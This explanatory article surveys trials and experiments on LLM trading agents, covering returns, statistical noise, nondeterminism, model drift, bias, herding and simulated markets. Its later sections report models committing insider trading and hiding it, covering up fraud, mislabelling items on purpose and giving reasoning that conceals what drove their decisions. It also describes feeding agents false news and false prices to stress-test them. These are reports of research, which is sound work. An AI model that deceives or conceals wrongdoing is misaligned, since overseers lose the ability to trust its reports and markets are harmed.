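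Academic trials have mostly avoided real money, which lets them test more models. In *LiveTradeBench*, 21 models managed paper portfolios from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each day they divided one portfolio among 15 American shares and cash, and another among contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. All 21 made money on shares, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%. But the models could not go short, and the S&P 500 rose by about 5% over the period, so most would have done better by buying the index. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket.

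The researchers also calculated what the models would have earned if their decisions had taken effect several days late. On Polymarket, the delay reduced returns by about 2%, which suggests that the models were responding to new information. On shares, a two-day delay very slightly improved the average result. The models' daily changes to their share holdings did not produce a measurable profit, though there may have been good reasons for them.

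*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave six models tools to search for news and prices themselves. The system runs on a simulated clock and appears to use paper trades. From 1 October to 7 November 2025, the Chinese model MiniMax-M2 made 9.6% on American shares, while a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index made 1.9%. Three of the six models beat that fund, but none beat the index of large Shanghai companies over the same weeks.

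Most trials compare models using the same software, although the software also affects the results. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) varied both in Agent Market Arena, a two-month trial with paper portfolios. It combined five models with four agent designs, including a single agent with a memory and a team of analysts who debate before a trader decides. Changing the design generally altered the results more than changing the model, but the model still mattered in some cases. With the single-agent design, trading Tesla shares returned 41% with GPT-4.1 and 11% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

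Simply holding Tesla would have earned 47%. The trial's scoring formula may have put the agents at a disadvantage here, because it records a return of zero on any day when an agent chose "hold", even though "hold" was supposed to mean keeping the current position.

A cheaper alternative to a live trial is to replay market data from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replayed prices and news from 3 March to 30 June 2025, a period that included the tariff shock. Each model started with $100,000 of pretend money and could trade shares in 20 large American companies. The paper's summary says that most models struggled to beat buying and holding, but its results show that eight of the 13 models had higher returns than buying and holding, and all 13 had a smaller worst loss.

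Researchers can run a replay more than once, which is an advantage over a live trial. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 made 1.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points between runs. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the standard deviation was 3.9 points, more than the gap between the average returns of most of the models. A firm that tested either model only once could easily have ranked it wrongly. Returns also depended on which stocks were available. Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% when it could trade only five different stocks and gained 3.2% with ten.

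Researchers have to keep replacing the data, though, because newer models may have read about the spring of 2025.

### How the models reacted to sudden falls

Two of the trials were running on 10 October 2025, when President Trump threatened large new tariffs on China and the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%, its largest one-day fall since April. DeepSeek V3.1 took part in both trials and had opposite results.

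In the trial by Fan and colleagues, DeepSeek found the tariff threat in a news search. It cut technology shares from about 99% of its portfolio to 70%, bought PepsiCo and an electricity company, and kept 17% in cash, which spared it much of the loss. In *LiveTradeBench*, DeepSeek was among the worst performers that day. The two trials gave it different shares to choose from and different access to news, and one let it trade every hour instead of once a day. A firm that saw only one of these trials could have concluded that DeepSeek handles shocks well or that it handles them badly, depending on which trial it saw.

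Fan and colleagues rely partly on DeepSeek's written reasoning to explain its escape, but such reasoning may not match what caused the orders. Two weeks later, the agent relied on a single news report, moved into Chinese banks and energy companies, and missed a rally that took Shanghai shares to a ten-year high.

The models in *LiveTradeBench* tended to shift their holdings in the same direction. During a rally in technology shares in late August, their average cash holding fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days. After the fall on 10 October, most of them raised cash, and several gave similar explanations that cited protection from volatility. Regulators fear this kind of herding, in which traders buy together after rises and sell together after falls. However, the evidence covers only one rally and one fall, and the paper trades could not affect prices.

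The models behaved less alike when cryptocurrencies fell in the first half of November. All six in Fan and colleagues' trial lost money. Gemini 2.5 Flash waited for clear news, held its coins throughout and lost 18.6%. GPT-5 kept rebalancing to fixed target weights as prices dropped and lost 16.4%. DeepSeek kept as much as 41% of its portfolio in cash, bought some coins after they had fallen and lost 12.2%. It was the only model to lose less than the crypto index, which fell 14.3%.

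### How little a short trial proves

Investors usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, its return above that of a safe investment divided by its volatility. A ratio of 1 over many years is a good result for a fund. Suppose the volatility is σ a year. The average return over T years then has a standard error of σ/√T, and dividing by σ gives the approximate error of the ratio:

standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio ≈ (σ/√T) / σ = 1/√T

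For a three-week trial, T is 3/52 and the error is about 4. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 would therefore show a ratio anywhere between −7 and 9 in most three-week periods. The trials compare as follows:

| Trial | Money | Length | Approximate error of the Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | Real | 17 days | 4.6 |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | Real | 2 weeks | 5.1 |
| AI-Trader, American shares | Apparently paper | 5 weeks | 3 |
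| *LiveTradeBench* | Paper | 50 trading days | 2.2 |
| Agent Market Arena | Paper | 2 months | 2.4 |
| StockBench | Replay of recent data | 82 trading days | 1.8 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest Sharpe ratio on shares in *LiveTradeBench*, at 2.64. The standard error was 2.2, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 7, and the best of 21 noisy results is likely to be partly luck. In Agent Market Arena, the single agent's best Sharpe ratio on Tesla was 6.47, compared with 6.00 for holding the shares. That difference is tiny for a two-month trial.

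A trial would need to last about eight years to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true ratio of 1 from zero. Recording profits every minute instead of every day would not shorten the trial, because the error depends on how long the trial lasts. Comparing two models in the same trial is somewhat easier, since a rise or fall in the whole market affects both.

GPT-5's loss in Alpha Arena likewise doesn't prove that it would lose money over a year, although a model that trades a hundred times a day will pay heavy fees in any market. Trading habits take much less time to measure than skill, because a model that makes a decision every few minutes makes hundreds in a day. But habits measured in one set of conditions may change in another, as Qwen's did between seasons.

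These trials also tested models from 2025 and earlier. Bots have quickly and nearly caught up with professionals in forecasting contests, so the 2025 trading losses are weak evidence about newer models.

### What is known about professional funds

Funds have reasons to keep both their methods and their mistakes private. Intelligent Alpha, an American firm, has a fund driven by LLMs and publishes a benchmark of how well ten models predict companies' earnings. According to ThinkAdvisor, the best result so far is from ChatGPT, which got the direction right 68% of the time for the fourth quarter of 2025. This is the firm's own figure, and it measures predictions of earnings, not returns. A company's shares can fall after good earnings if investors expected better.

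Doug Clinton, who runs Intelligent Alpha, says the models usually improve with each release but have personalities that a firm has to manage almost as it would a human analyst's. He says that telling a model it is showing a bias can improve its results. This works only if someone notices the bias first. The large banks and investment firms named by 凤凰网 avoid some of this risk by leaving trading decisions to people.

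Public contests may understate what LLMs could do inside a professional fund. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, points out that contest models lack a top hedge fund's private research and fast, cheap trading, and he expects they would do better with these advantages. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, a blog post, argues that the public results so far are indistinguishable from random, but that a successful strategy would stay secret for some time. This is plausible because publicity would attract imitators who compete away the profit. If funds do keep successful strategies secret, their silence is not evidence for or against LLM trading.

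Trading accidents are also hard to study, because outsiders can't see which orders came from a language model, and a fund that loses money on a model's bad decision may never explain the loss in public. The incidents with AI agents that the Bank of England has cited offer little evidence about trading decisions. Alpha Arena's losses are unusually well documented, because anyone can check the first season's trades on a public ledger. The models traded the organiser's own money, in accounts of $10,000, which are far too small to disturb a market.

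## Experiments that change one input to a model

Alpha Arena's two contests differed in so many ways that nobody can tell why Qwen traded much more often in the second. In a controlled experiment, the researcher keeps the market facts in the prompt the same, changes one other detail and counts how often the model's decision changes.

Researchers can also choose the conditions, which they can't do in a live trial. A prompt can describe a day when shares and bonds fall together, or an invented company that can't have appeared in the model's training data. *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (2026) uses 24 sets of invented earnings figures. Within each set, the prompt can vary whether profits beat expectations, whether the shares had been rising, and whether the commentary sounds positive or negative. The prompt states that the commentary is opinion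 and adds no facts. If a model's forecast changes when only the commentary does, the model is reacting to tone rather than information.

### Separating an effect from chance

In the example from the first section, a model answers the Halden Motors headline with "sell" 50% of the time, "hold" 30% and "buy" 20%. Suppose a researcher adds the sentence "Halden was founded in 1962" to see whether an irrelevant fact changes the decision. Even without the new sentence, the chance that two runs of the prompt give different answers is:

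1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62, or 62%

A researcher who ran each version once would therefore see the decision change 62% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

The remedy is to run both versions many times and compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the original prompt produces 50 sales in 100 runs and the altered one produces 62. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.50 × 0.50/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

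The 95% range for the effect is about −2 to 26 percentage points, so the effect could be zero. If 400 runs of each version had produced the same proportions, the range would be 5 to 19 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

These runs test only one headline. To find out how the model treats recalls in general, the researcher needs many headlines and should run each unchanged prompt at least twice, to measure how often the decision changes when the prompt doesn't. An automated trading system described in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) runs a similar check after a change to its instructions. It replays recorded inputs through the old and new prompts, and reruns the old prompt to measure the model's own variation. Such checks are affordable. The system's 1,632 recorded model calls cost $455, and at that price the 800 runs in the Halden example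 would cost about $220.

### The same prompt, different orders

Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaForgeBench*, measured this variation in a trading task. Six models saw Bitcoin's recent prices and technical indicators for each day of 2025 and answered buy, hold or sell. Each model went through the year five times at a temperature of zero, which should give repeatable answers, and five times at 0.7. The average agreement between runs was:

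| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36–48% | 32–41% |

On the paper's second measure, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement at temperature zero is higher, at 61%, but still the lowest of the six models. GPT-5.2's agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the model answered "hold" on more than 80% of days. Two traders who independently held on 80% of days, and otherwise bought and sold equally often, would agree about two-thirds of the time. The temperature setting may also have had no effect on GPT-5.2, since at least one GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature.

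Small differences in answers led to large differences in profit. The results of DeepSeek's five runs at temperature zero ranged from a gain of about 10% to a loss of about 40%, partly because every purchase put the whole account into Bitcoin. A single different answer could therefore leave one run fully invested and another in cash.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A vendor's server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition, so a fund's trade can depend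 on how busy the server was.

The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have almost the same score, but a long passage of reasoning contains many such near-ties. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

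When the engineers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the processing time from 26 seconds to 42. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers can apply this fix, but a firm that rents a model depends on the vendor to offer it. In *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), a locally run trading model gave identical replies to identical prompts more than 99.8% of the time, even weeks apart.

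Real trading systems often use higher temperatures. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) replayed situations that their company's crypto trading agents had faced. They set the temperature to 0.6 and did not let the models stay out of the market. Over three repeats of each situation, Claude Fable 5 changed which asset it traded, or whether it bet on a rise or a fall, in 35% of cases. Two Qwen3.7 models did so in 90–95% of cases. The inconsistency had no measurable cost, because the choices were no better than chance. But a risk manager has to know which way the fund will bet, even if both bets have the same expected profit.

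Other tests found little variation between runs. In *EvolveTrade* (2026), a basic GPT-5-mini agent returned an average of 1.89% in January 2025, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across three runs. In *QuantEval* (2026), average scores on financial questions varied by less than half a point between runs. Overall returns and average scores can stay almost the same even when individual decisions change, because some changes help and others hurt.

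Zhang and colleagues suggest having LLMs write trading rules instead of placing orders. When the six models wrote strategies as code and ordinary software ran it, changing the temperature altered the Sharpe ratio by less than 0.008. This resembles the safer practice Hall described. The model might still write a different rule next time, but once the firm has adopted a rule, the same prices always produce the same order.

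### When the vendor changes the model

A vendor can change how it runs a model, or put a different model behind the same name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that in both cases the customer's earlier test results no longer describe the model in use, and that the customer cannot tell this from the results themselves.

In the best-known example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that they also asked the same version twice and its answers differed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, so chance was a poor explanation for the large changes. It also cites a newer test in which Kirgis and colleagues examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between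 harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

Vendors also offer dated versions of their models that are supposed to stay fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. In May, GPT-4o's judgements strongly influenced other agents' preferences. In June, the measured influence was exactly zero in all eight repetitions. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update, and the researchers checked that the procedure and the model's name were the same in both months. Their explanation is plausible, but a result of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the test software.

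Users sometimes don't know which model they are testing. Vendors replaced several models during the tests of Spanish share picks in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), and the Perplexity platform did not disclose which model had answered each question.

A firm can look for changes by keeping a fixed set of test cases and rerunning them regularly. *RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure:

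drift = cases where the old and new versions decide differently ÷ all cases

Suppose a fund keeps 500 headlines for testing, and two runs of the old version of its model give different decisions on 30 of them (6%). If the old and new versions differ on 70 (14%), the model's behavior has probably changed, and staff should read those 70 cases. Like any test on familiar cases, this check can miss changes that appear only in new conditions.

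### Irrelevant and false information

When models including GPT-4 labelled financial text in *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024), rewording the instructions reduced the agreement between their labels more than rerunning the same prompt did. These models are old, but Nof1 found the same sensitivity to wording in its trading contests. The backtests with hidden names showed that company names can also affect how a model interprets news.

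The information shown to an agent also affects its trades. The crypto agents studied by Barton and colleagues could trade about a hundred assets and saw lists of the three that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three most heavily traded. They bought or sold the third-biggest riser 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was not on the list of risers, although the two were in similar market conditions. Listing four assets instead of three would probably have changed what the agents traded.

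Models also give weight to opinions in their source material. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models long analyst reports with and without the analyst's rating. The models' recommendations matched the rating significantly more often when the report included it, and fake opinions also influenced them. Larger and more advanced models were not necessarily more independent. Following a professional's rating can be reasonable, but if a thousand agents read the same rating, their trades may not be independent even if the agents use different models.

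In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) corrupted one part of a trading agent at a time. Their agents started with $5,000 and traded Nasdaq-100 shares in a replay of market data from one October. One agent, which chose its own tools and sources, made 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% when the researchers added false stories. These figures have no error ranges, and the repeated runs in StockBench suggest that the differences may be partly luck.

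The effect of false account data was much too large to dismiss in this way. The researchers told a second agent, which followed fixed steps, that it still held shares it had already sold. The agent kept selling them, and because the system allowed short selling, it ended up with a bet against the shares several times the size of its account. The market rose, and the account fell from $5,000 to $1,929.

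The first agent received the opposite false report, that it never held a particular share, and kept buying more of it. This raised its return from 7.8% to 9.8%, because the share happened to go up. A firm that watched only profits would have seen nothing wrong, even though the largest holding had grown from 39% of the portfolio to 63%.

In another test, Yan and colleagues supplied false prices that showed Apple and Microsoft shares falling by about 60% in a day. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. When the false prices recovered the next day, it sold everything, and on the third day it made no trades because it was still counting nine Apple shares it had already sold. A fall this large might be real in an extreme market, so it would be hard to write a rule that rejected every such price. The mistake on the third day is easier to prevent, because ordinary software can compare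 the agent's account of its holdings with the broker's records.

Researchers can also remove an input to find out whether an agent was using it. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) removed the news headlines from agents trading through the 2020 crash, and the agents earned as much as before. This test used two models and only six pairs of runs, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Rules in the prompt changed how much the agents invested but not what they bought. The agents also sold near the bottom of the crash and bought back late, which is the behaviour regulators worry about.

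### Preferences the model already has

If the arguments for buying and selling a share are equally strong, any consistent choice must come from the model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, used this idea to look for built-in preferences. For each of 427 large American companies, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell. Each reason to buy predicted a 5% rise and each reason to sell a 5% fall. Six other models then had to choose, ten times per company, with the reasons in a different random order each time. The preference score for a company is:

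score = |number of "buy" answers − number of "sell" answers| ÷ 10

A score of 1 means that the model gave the same answer all ten times. The averages for the 11 sectors of the economy covered these ranges:

| Model | Lowest sector | Highest sector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
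| Mistral 24B | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Ten coin tosses would score about 0.25 on average, not zero, because they rarely split evenly. Llama and DeepSeek gave clearly one-sided answers on most companies, while the answers from GPT-4.1 and Mistral were much closer to chance.

Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models prefer large companies. DeepSeek, for example, scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of the companies and 0.67 for the smallest. But the score does not distinguish "buy" answers from "sell" answers, so it shows that DeepSeek's answers were firmer for large companies, not that they were more favourable. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) provides more direct evidence of preferences, finding that seven models consistently recommended particular investments, such as Apple shares.

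In a further test, Lee and colleagues gave six models one argument that a recent price trend would continue and another that it would reverse. All six chose the reversal more often, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Qwen3-235B had the strongest preference for reversals. Yet the agents in the study by Barton and colleagues, most of which ran on a later Qwen model, tended to trade assets that had just risen sharply. The agents' owners had written their strategies, and their screens listed the biggest risers, so both results can be right. A preference measured with invented arguments may not hold in a system with different instructions.

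Lee and colleagues also tested how firmly the models held their preferences. The models almost always changed their decisions when all the evidence opposed their preferred choice. They changed far less often when three reasons opposed the choice and two supported it, especially models with high scores such as Llama and DeepSeek. In the test on price trends, most models reversed their choice less than 60% of the time even when the opposing evidence predicted a 15% move and the supporting evidence only 5%.

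This could be dangerous when the market changes, because the model's preferences would reflect the old market and the first news of a change is usually mixed. But a model that knows a lot about Microsoft may be right not to let a few invented sentences outweigh that knowledge. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models might just add up the percentages, in which case the test would measure arithmetic rather than bias.

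Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, found that a newer model can respond less to private information than an older one. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol the same anonymous financial data on 50 company-quarters, then changed only a private research estimate of the next earnings. When the data included past share returns, the newer model's forecasts moved about 6% less than the older one's. Without those returns, the gap was about half as large. This fits Shimao's theory that private information adds less for a forecaster who can already extract more from public data. A weak response to new evidence is therefore not enough to show that a model gives that evidence too little weight.

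### Pressure to break the rules

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play a trader at an invented firm called WhiteStone. While managers were pressing the trader for better results, it received a tip about a merger involving Linear Group that it could not legally use. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) summarises the outcome as insider trading and concealment. Scheurer's team also varied the setting, including the amount of pressure and the apparent risk of getting caught.

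Researchers still use the scenario, although GPT-4 is now several generations old. *When Agents Collude* (October 2026) uses it to test a training method meant to reduce deception, and measures the percentage of runs in which an agent buys Linear Group stock after the tip.

Recent experiments with other scenarios have had mixed results. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared the advice that seven AI models and a group of people gave to investors considering fraudulent investments. When the investor was keen to go ahead, the human advisers endorsed the investment about 14% of the time and the models never did. The human advisers were also more likely than the models to drop their warnings when the investor pushed back.

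In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), none of nine models gave way significantly when a client asked for a lower accounting estimate. When the client hinted at a job offer, eight of the nine reported it to someone more senior. But the models gave way when a partner in the audit firm, or a colleague, asked for a more conservative estimate. Such deference is usually harmless in auditing, but in a falling market the cautious choice for a trading agent may be to sell, even if its sales help push prices down further.

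*I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that, in tests where a company's interests conflicted with the law, some of the company's agents explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime. *A Push Down the Mountain* cites an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which one model deliberately mislabelled 74.4% of items. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence of the task, the rate fell to 3.3%. So a firm can't assume that an agent that obeys the rules under one set of instructions will obey them under another.

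### Whether the stated reason caused the decision

Many trading systems ask the model to explain each order. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what caused the output, and researchers can test it by changing one input. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a cue added. When the cue changes the answer, they check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, by adding a hint about the answer to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the models used the hint, it appeared in Claude's reasoning 25% of the time on average and in DeepSeek's 39%. In most cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer.

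*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. Models sometimes gave the same answer to two opposite questions and justified each with a different argument. Reasoning models did this less often than others, but they still did it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier work, faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model, and a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the explanation it shows the user. That difference matters to trading firms because some vendors give customers only a summary of the reasoning.

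The simple test can also be too easy to pass, because a model that repeated the whole prompt in its explanation would always mention the cue. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a stricter test, which checks whether explanations mention influential words more often than words that made little difference.

Incomplete explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation generally helps to predict its answers to related questions. Some explanations were badly misleading, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned more than $50,000 a year and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person's race to black and marital status to divorced but kept the occupation the same, Claude reversed its prediction, even though its original explanation had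 not mentioned race or marital status.

Most tests on financial decisions concern lending or compliance, not trading. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications, and also tested them on hiring and university admissions. It searched for details that significantly change the decisions but are missing from the models' reasoning, and found several.

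Barton and colleagues told trading agents to work out, before opening a position, how far the price could move before the exchange would close the position to cover its losses. The agents wrote down this distance in 45% of cases, but did not take smaller positions in those cases. The exchange later closed 5.8% of the positions with a stated distance and 1.2% of the others, so the calculation was not a sign of caution. Writing down the distance probably didn't cause the losses, since agents may have done it mostly for their riskier trades.

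### Using a written rationale

Suppose a risk manager reads that the fund's model sold Halden because of the recall. The explanation might be accurate for that run, but another run of the same prompt might produce a purchase with an equally convincing explanation. The manager should rerun the prompt behind an important order several times before relying on the model's explanation for it.

The manager can also delete the supposed reason from the input. If removing the recall from the headline lowers the share of "sell" answers from 50% to 20%, the recall clearly mattered. If the share stays at 50%, the explanation is doubtful but could still be true, because the model might have sold for another reason once the recall was gone.

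*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) applies this kind of test to money-laundering alerts. It removes a piece of evidence that the model cited and measures whether the model updates its explanation properly. A system that only searched for relevant documents scored 0.57 out of 1, and adding automatic checks raised the score to 0.76. Such checks make explanations more reliable, but at 0.76 many are still too unreliable for a manager to trust.

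A written rationale is most useful for finding mistakes it happens to reveal. If the agent in *TradeTrap* writes that it holds nine Apple shares, a manager can check the account and see that it doesn't. But if the rationale leaves out a factor, the manager can't conclude that the factor had no influence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's short explanation in Nof1's test also omitted the rule the model was getting around.

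For the same reason, risk limits should not depend on what the model writes. When Barton and colleagues recalculated their agents' past trades with an automatic order to sell after a fixed loss or gain, the average result improved by 0.39% of the position. Asking the agents to state their risk had no such benefit. The firm also needs to record the full prompt, the settings and the model version for every order, because nobody can run these tests later without them.

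### Artificial cases and recognised tests

Most of these experiments use invented situations with clear choices. A real trader rarely sees two reasons to buy and three to sell, each with an exact predicted price move. A model that favours the wrong side in such a test might do better with a full set of accounts. Many of the tested models are also out of date. Results for GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet don't show how Claude Fable 5.2 would behave, but a firm can repeat the tests on a new model within days, much faster than running another live trial.

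Models may also recognise a test, as Breeden warned. The story of WhiteStone and Linear Group has been public since 2023, so newer models were probably trained on accounts of it, including what GPT-4 did wrong. If a new model refuses to make the trade, it may have learned to obey the law, or it may only recognise the story. Researchers can investigate this by changing the names and details but keeping the dilemma, though a model might still recognise the situation as a test.

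Changing one input at a time also leaves out combinations of changes, which matter in a crisis and which models handled badly in *WhatIf-Bench*. Testing every combination of just ten details, each present or absent, would take 1,024 prompts. At 400 runs per prompt, that is about 410,000 runs, which would cost around $114,000 at the price in the earlier example. Even then, the tests might omit a detail that matters in the next crisis.

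## Simulated markets with many AI traders

Suppose a fund knows from testing that its model will sell Halden Motors after nine out of ten recall headlines. The fund can still be badly wrong about how much it will lose, because the price it gets depends on how other traders respond to the same headline. Tests of a single model can't measure this, so researchers build simulated markets in which artificial traders trade with one another and no one loses real money in a crash.

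### How predictable traders make an unpredictable market

Imagine that some of the agents in a market follow a rule that everyone has read: for every 1% that prices fall, sell a fixed fraction of your shares. If each 1% fall leads to sales that lower the price by another κ%, the falls add up to:

total fall = initial fall × (1 + κ + κ² + ...) = initial fall ÷ (1 − κ)

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derives this formula for a market in which price changes are proportional to sales. In such a market, κ rises in step with the share of the market's money that follows the rule. Suppose κ is 0.5 when that share is 10%, and bad news arrives that would lower prices by 2% on its own:

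| Money following the rule | κ | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 4% |
| 16% | 0.8 | 10% |
| 19% | 0.95 | 40% |

At 20%, κ reaches 1 and the formula no longer limits the fall, though in practice new buyers or a trading halt would eventually stop it. The agents follow the same rule in every row, so the result depends on how much money is traded under it, which a firm can't find out by testing its own agent.

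Real agents won't all follow one rule, and where they differ, some of their trades cancel out. How much cancels depends on the correlation between their positions, ρ, which is 0 if the positions are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If there are N traders, each trader's position has variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the average position is:

(1/N²) × [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

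Adding traders shrinks (1 − ρ)/N towards zero but has no effect on the ρ that follows it. With 1,000 traders and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is:

σ² × (0.7/1,000 + 0.3) = 0.3007σ²

The variance would be 0.307σ² with only 100 traders, so the other 900 make almost no difference. If all 1,000 traders were independent, it would be 0.001σ².

If each trader's daily net order has a standard deviation of £1 million, the combined order of 1,000 independent traders has a standard deviation of about £32 million. If any two traders' orders have a correlation of 0.3, that figure rises to about £548 million, and the thousand traders are only as diverse as three or four independent ones.

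### How alike different models are

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation for LLMs in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 trading situations that varied the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's orders that the gap could explain and compared what was left.

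The variance of these leftover orders was 0.021 for a single model. For the average of a very large group of models, it could not fall below 0.010, which implies a correlation between models of a little under 0.5. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but pairs from the same vendor were not significantly more alike than other pairs. If this holds generally, a fund that switches to a rival vendor's model may gain less independence than it expects.

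The sample is small, though. Seven models make 21 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each model appears in six of them. The leftover orders are also not necessarily mistakes. If several models all trade less when volatility is high, their orders will be correlated for a good reason.

Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets in which copies of one LLM traded alongside noise traders, who place random orders. The fair value of the only share jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The LLMs received a signal of the fair value, and the price followed that value more closely when there were more LLMs. The models' similarity was useful in these markets because they were all responding to accurate information.

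In another version, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. The price now moved further from fair value as the number of LLMs increased, and when all the traders were LLMs, the average error was five to seven times the baseline. All of the LLMs' orders had pushed the price towards fair value when the commentary was neutral, but with the false comments the share that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

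The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured obedience. A careful analyst with no other information might have sold too. The experiment still shows that a market full of similar models can be very accurate or very inaccurate depending on a source they all read. In *TradeTrap*, by contrast, the fake news and false prices reached one agent at a time, and the damage was limited to that agent's account.

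### Bubbles in laboratory markets

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, repeated a well-known experiment in which human traders tend to create bubbles. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash, and the market runs for 30 periods. A share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1 each period, with equal odds, and cash earns 5% interest. The fair value of a share is the average dividend divided by the interest rate:

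0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14

A share is worth 14, the amount of cash that would earn the same 0.7 in interest. The experimenters also buy back every share for 14 at the end, so nobody has a good reason to pay 30 for one.

Each LLM market had 20 copies of one model, which could write notes to themselves between periods. Henning and colleagues compared them with 19 markets of human traders, who included Caltech students and staff and people recruited online. They published squared errors, and taking the square root gives the typical distance of the price from 14:

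| Traders | Typical distance from fair value |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People (average of the human markets) | 20.7 |

All six models stayed much closer to fair value than people did, but their errors differed. Grok-2's markets had a bubble and a crash, GPT-3.5's prices kept rising without a crash, and Gemini's fell well below 14 before recovering. Prices in the human markets never fell that far below 14. The models' trading strategies also varied less than people's.

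The researchers then put four copies of each of the six models in one market of 24 traders. Prices stayed near 14 in two of the three runs. The third run had a clear bubble, though smaller than is typical with human traders, and a burst of trading near the end. Someone who knew how each model behaved on its own and had seen the two calm runs would probably not have predicted the bubble.

The models may have done better in this experiment than they would in a real market. Economists have run laboratory markets like this since the 1980s, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of them and the finding that people overpay. The instructions also contained everything needed to calculate the fair value. Nobody can calculate the value of a real company so exactly, and estimates differ most in a crisis.

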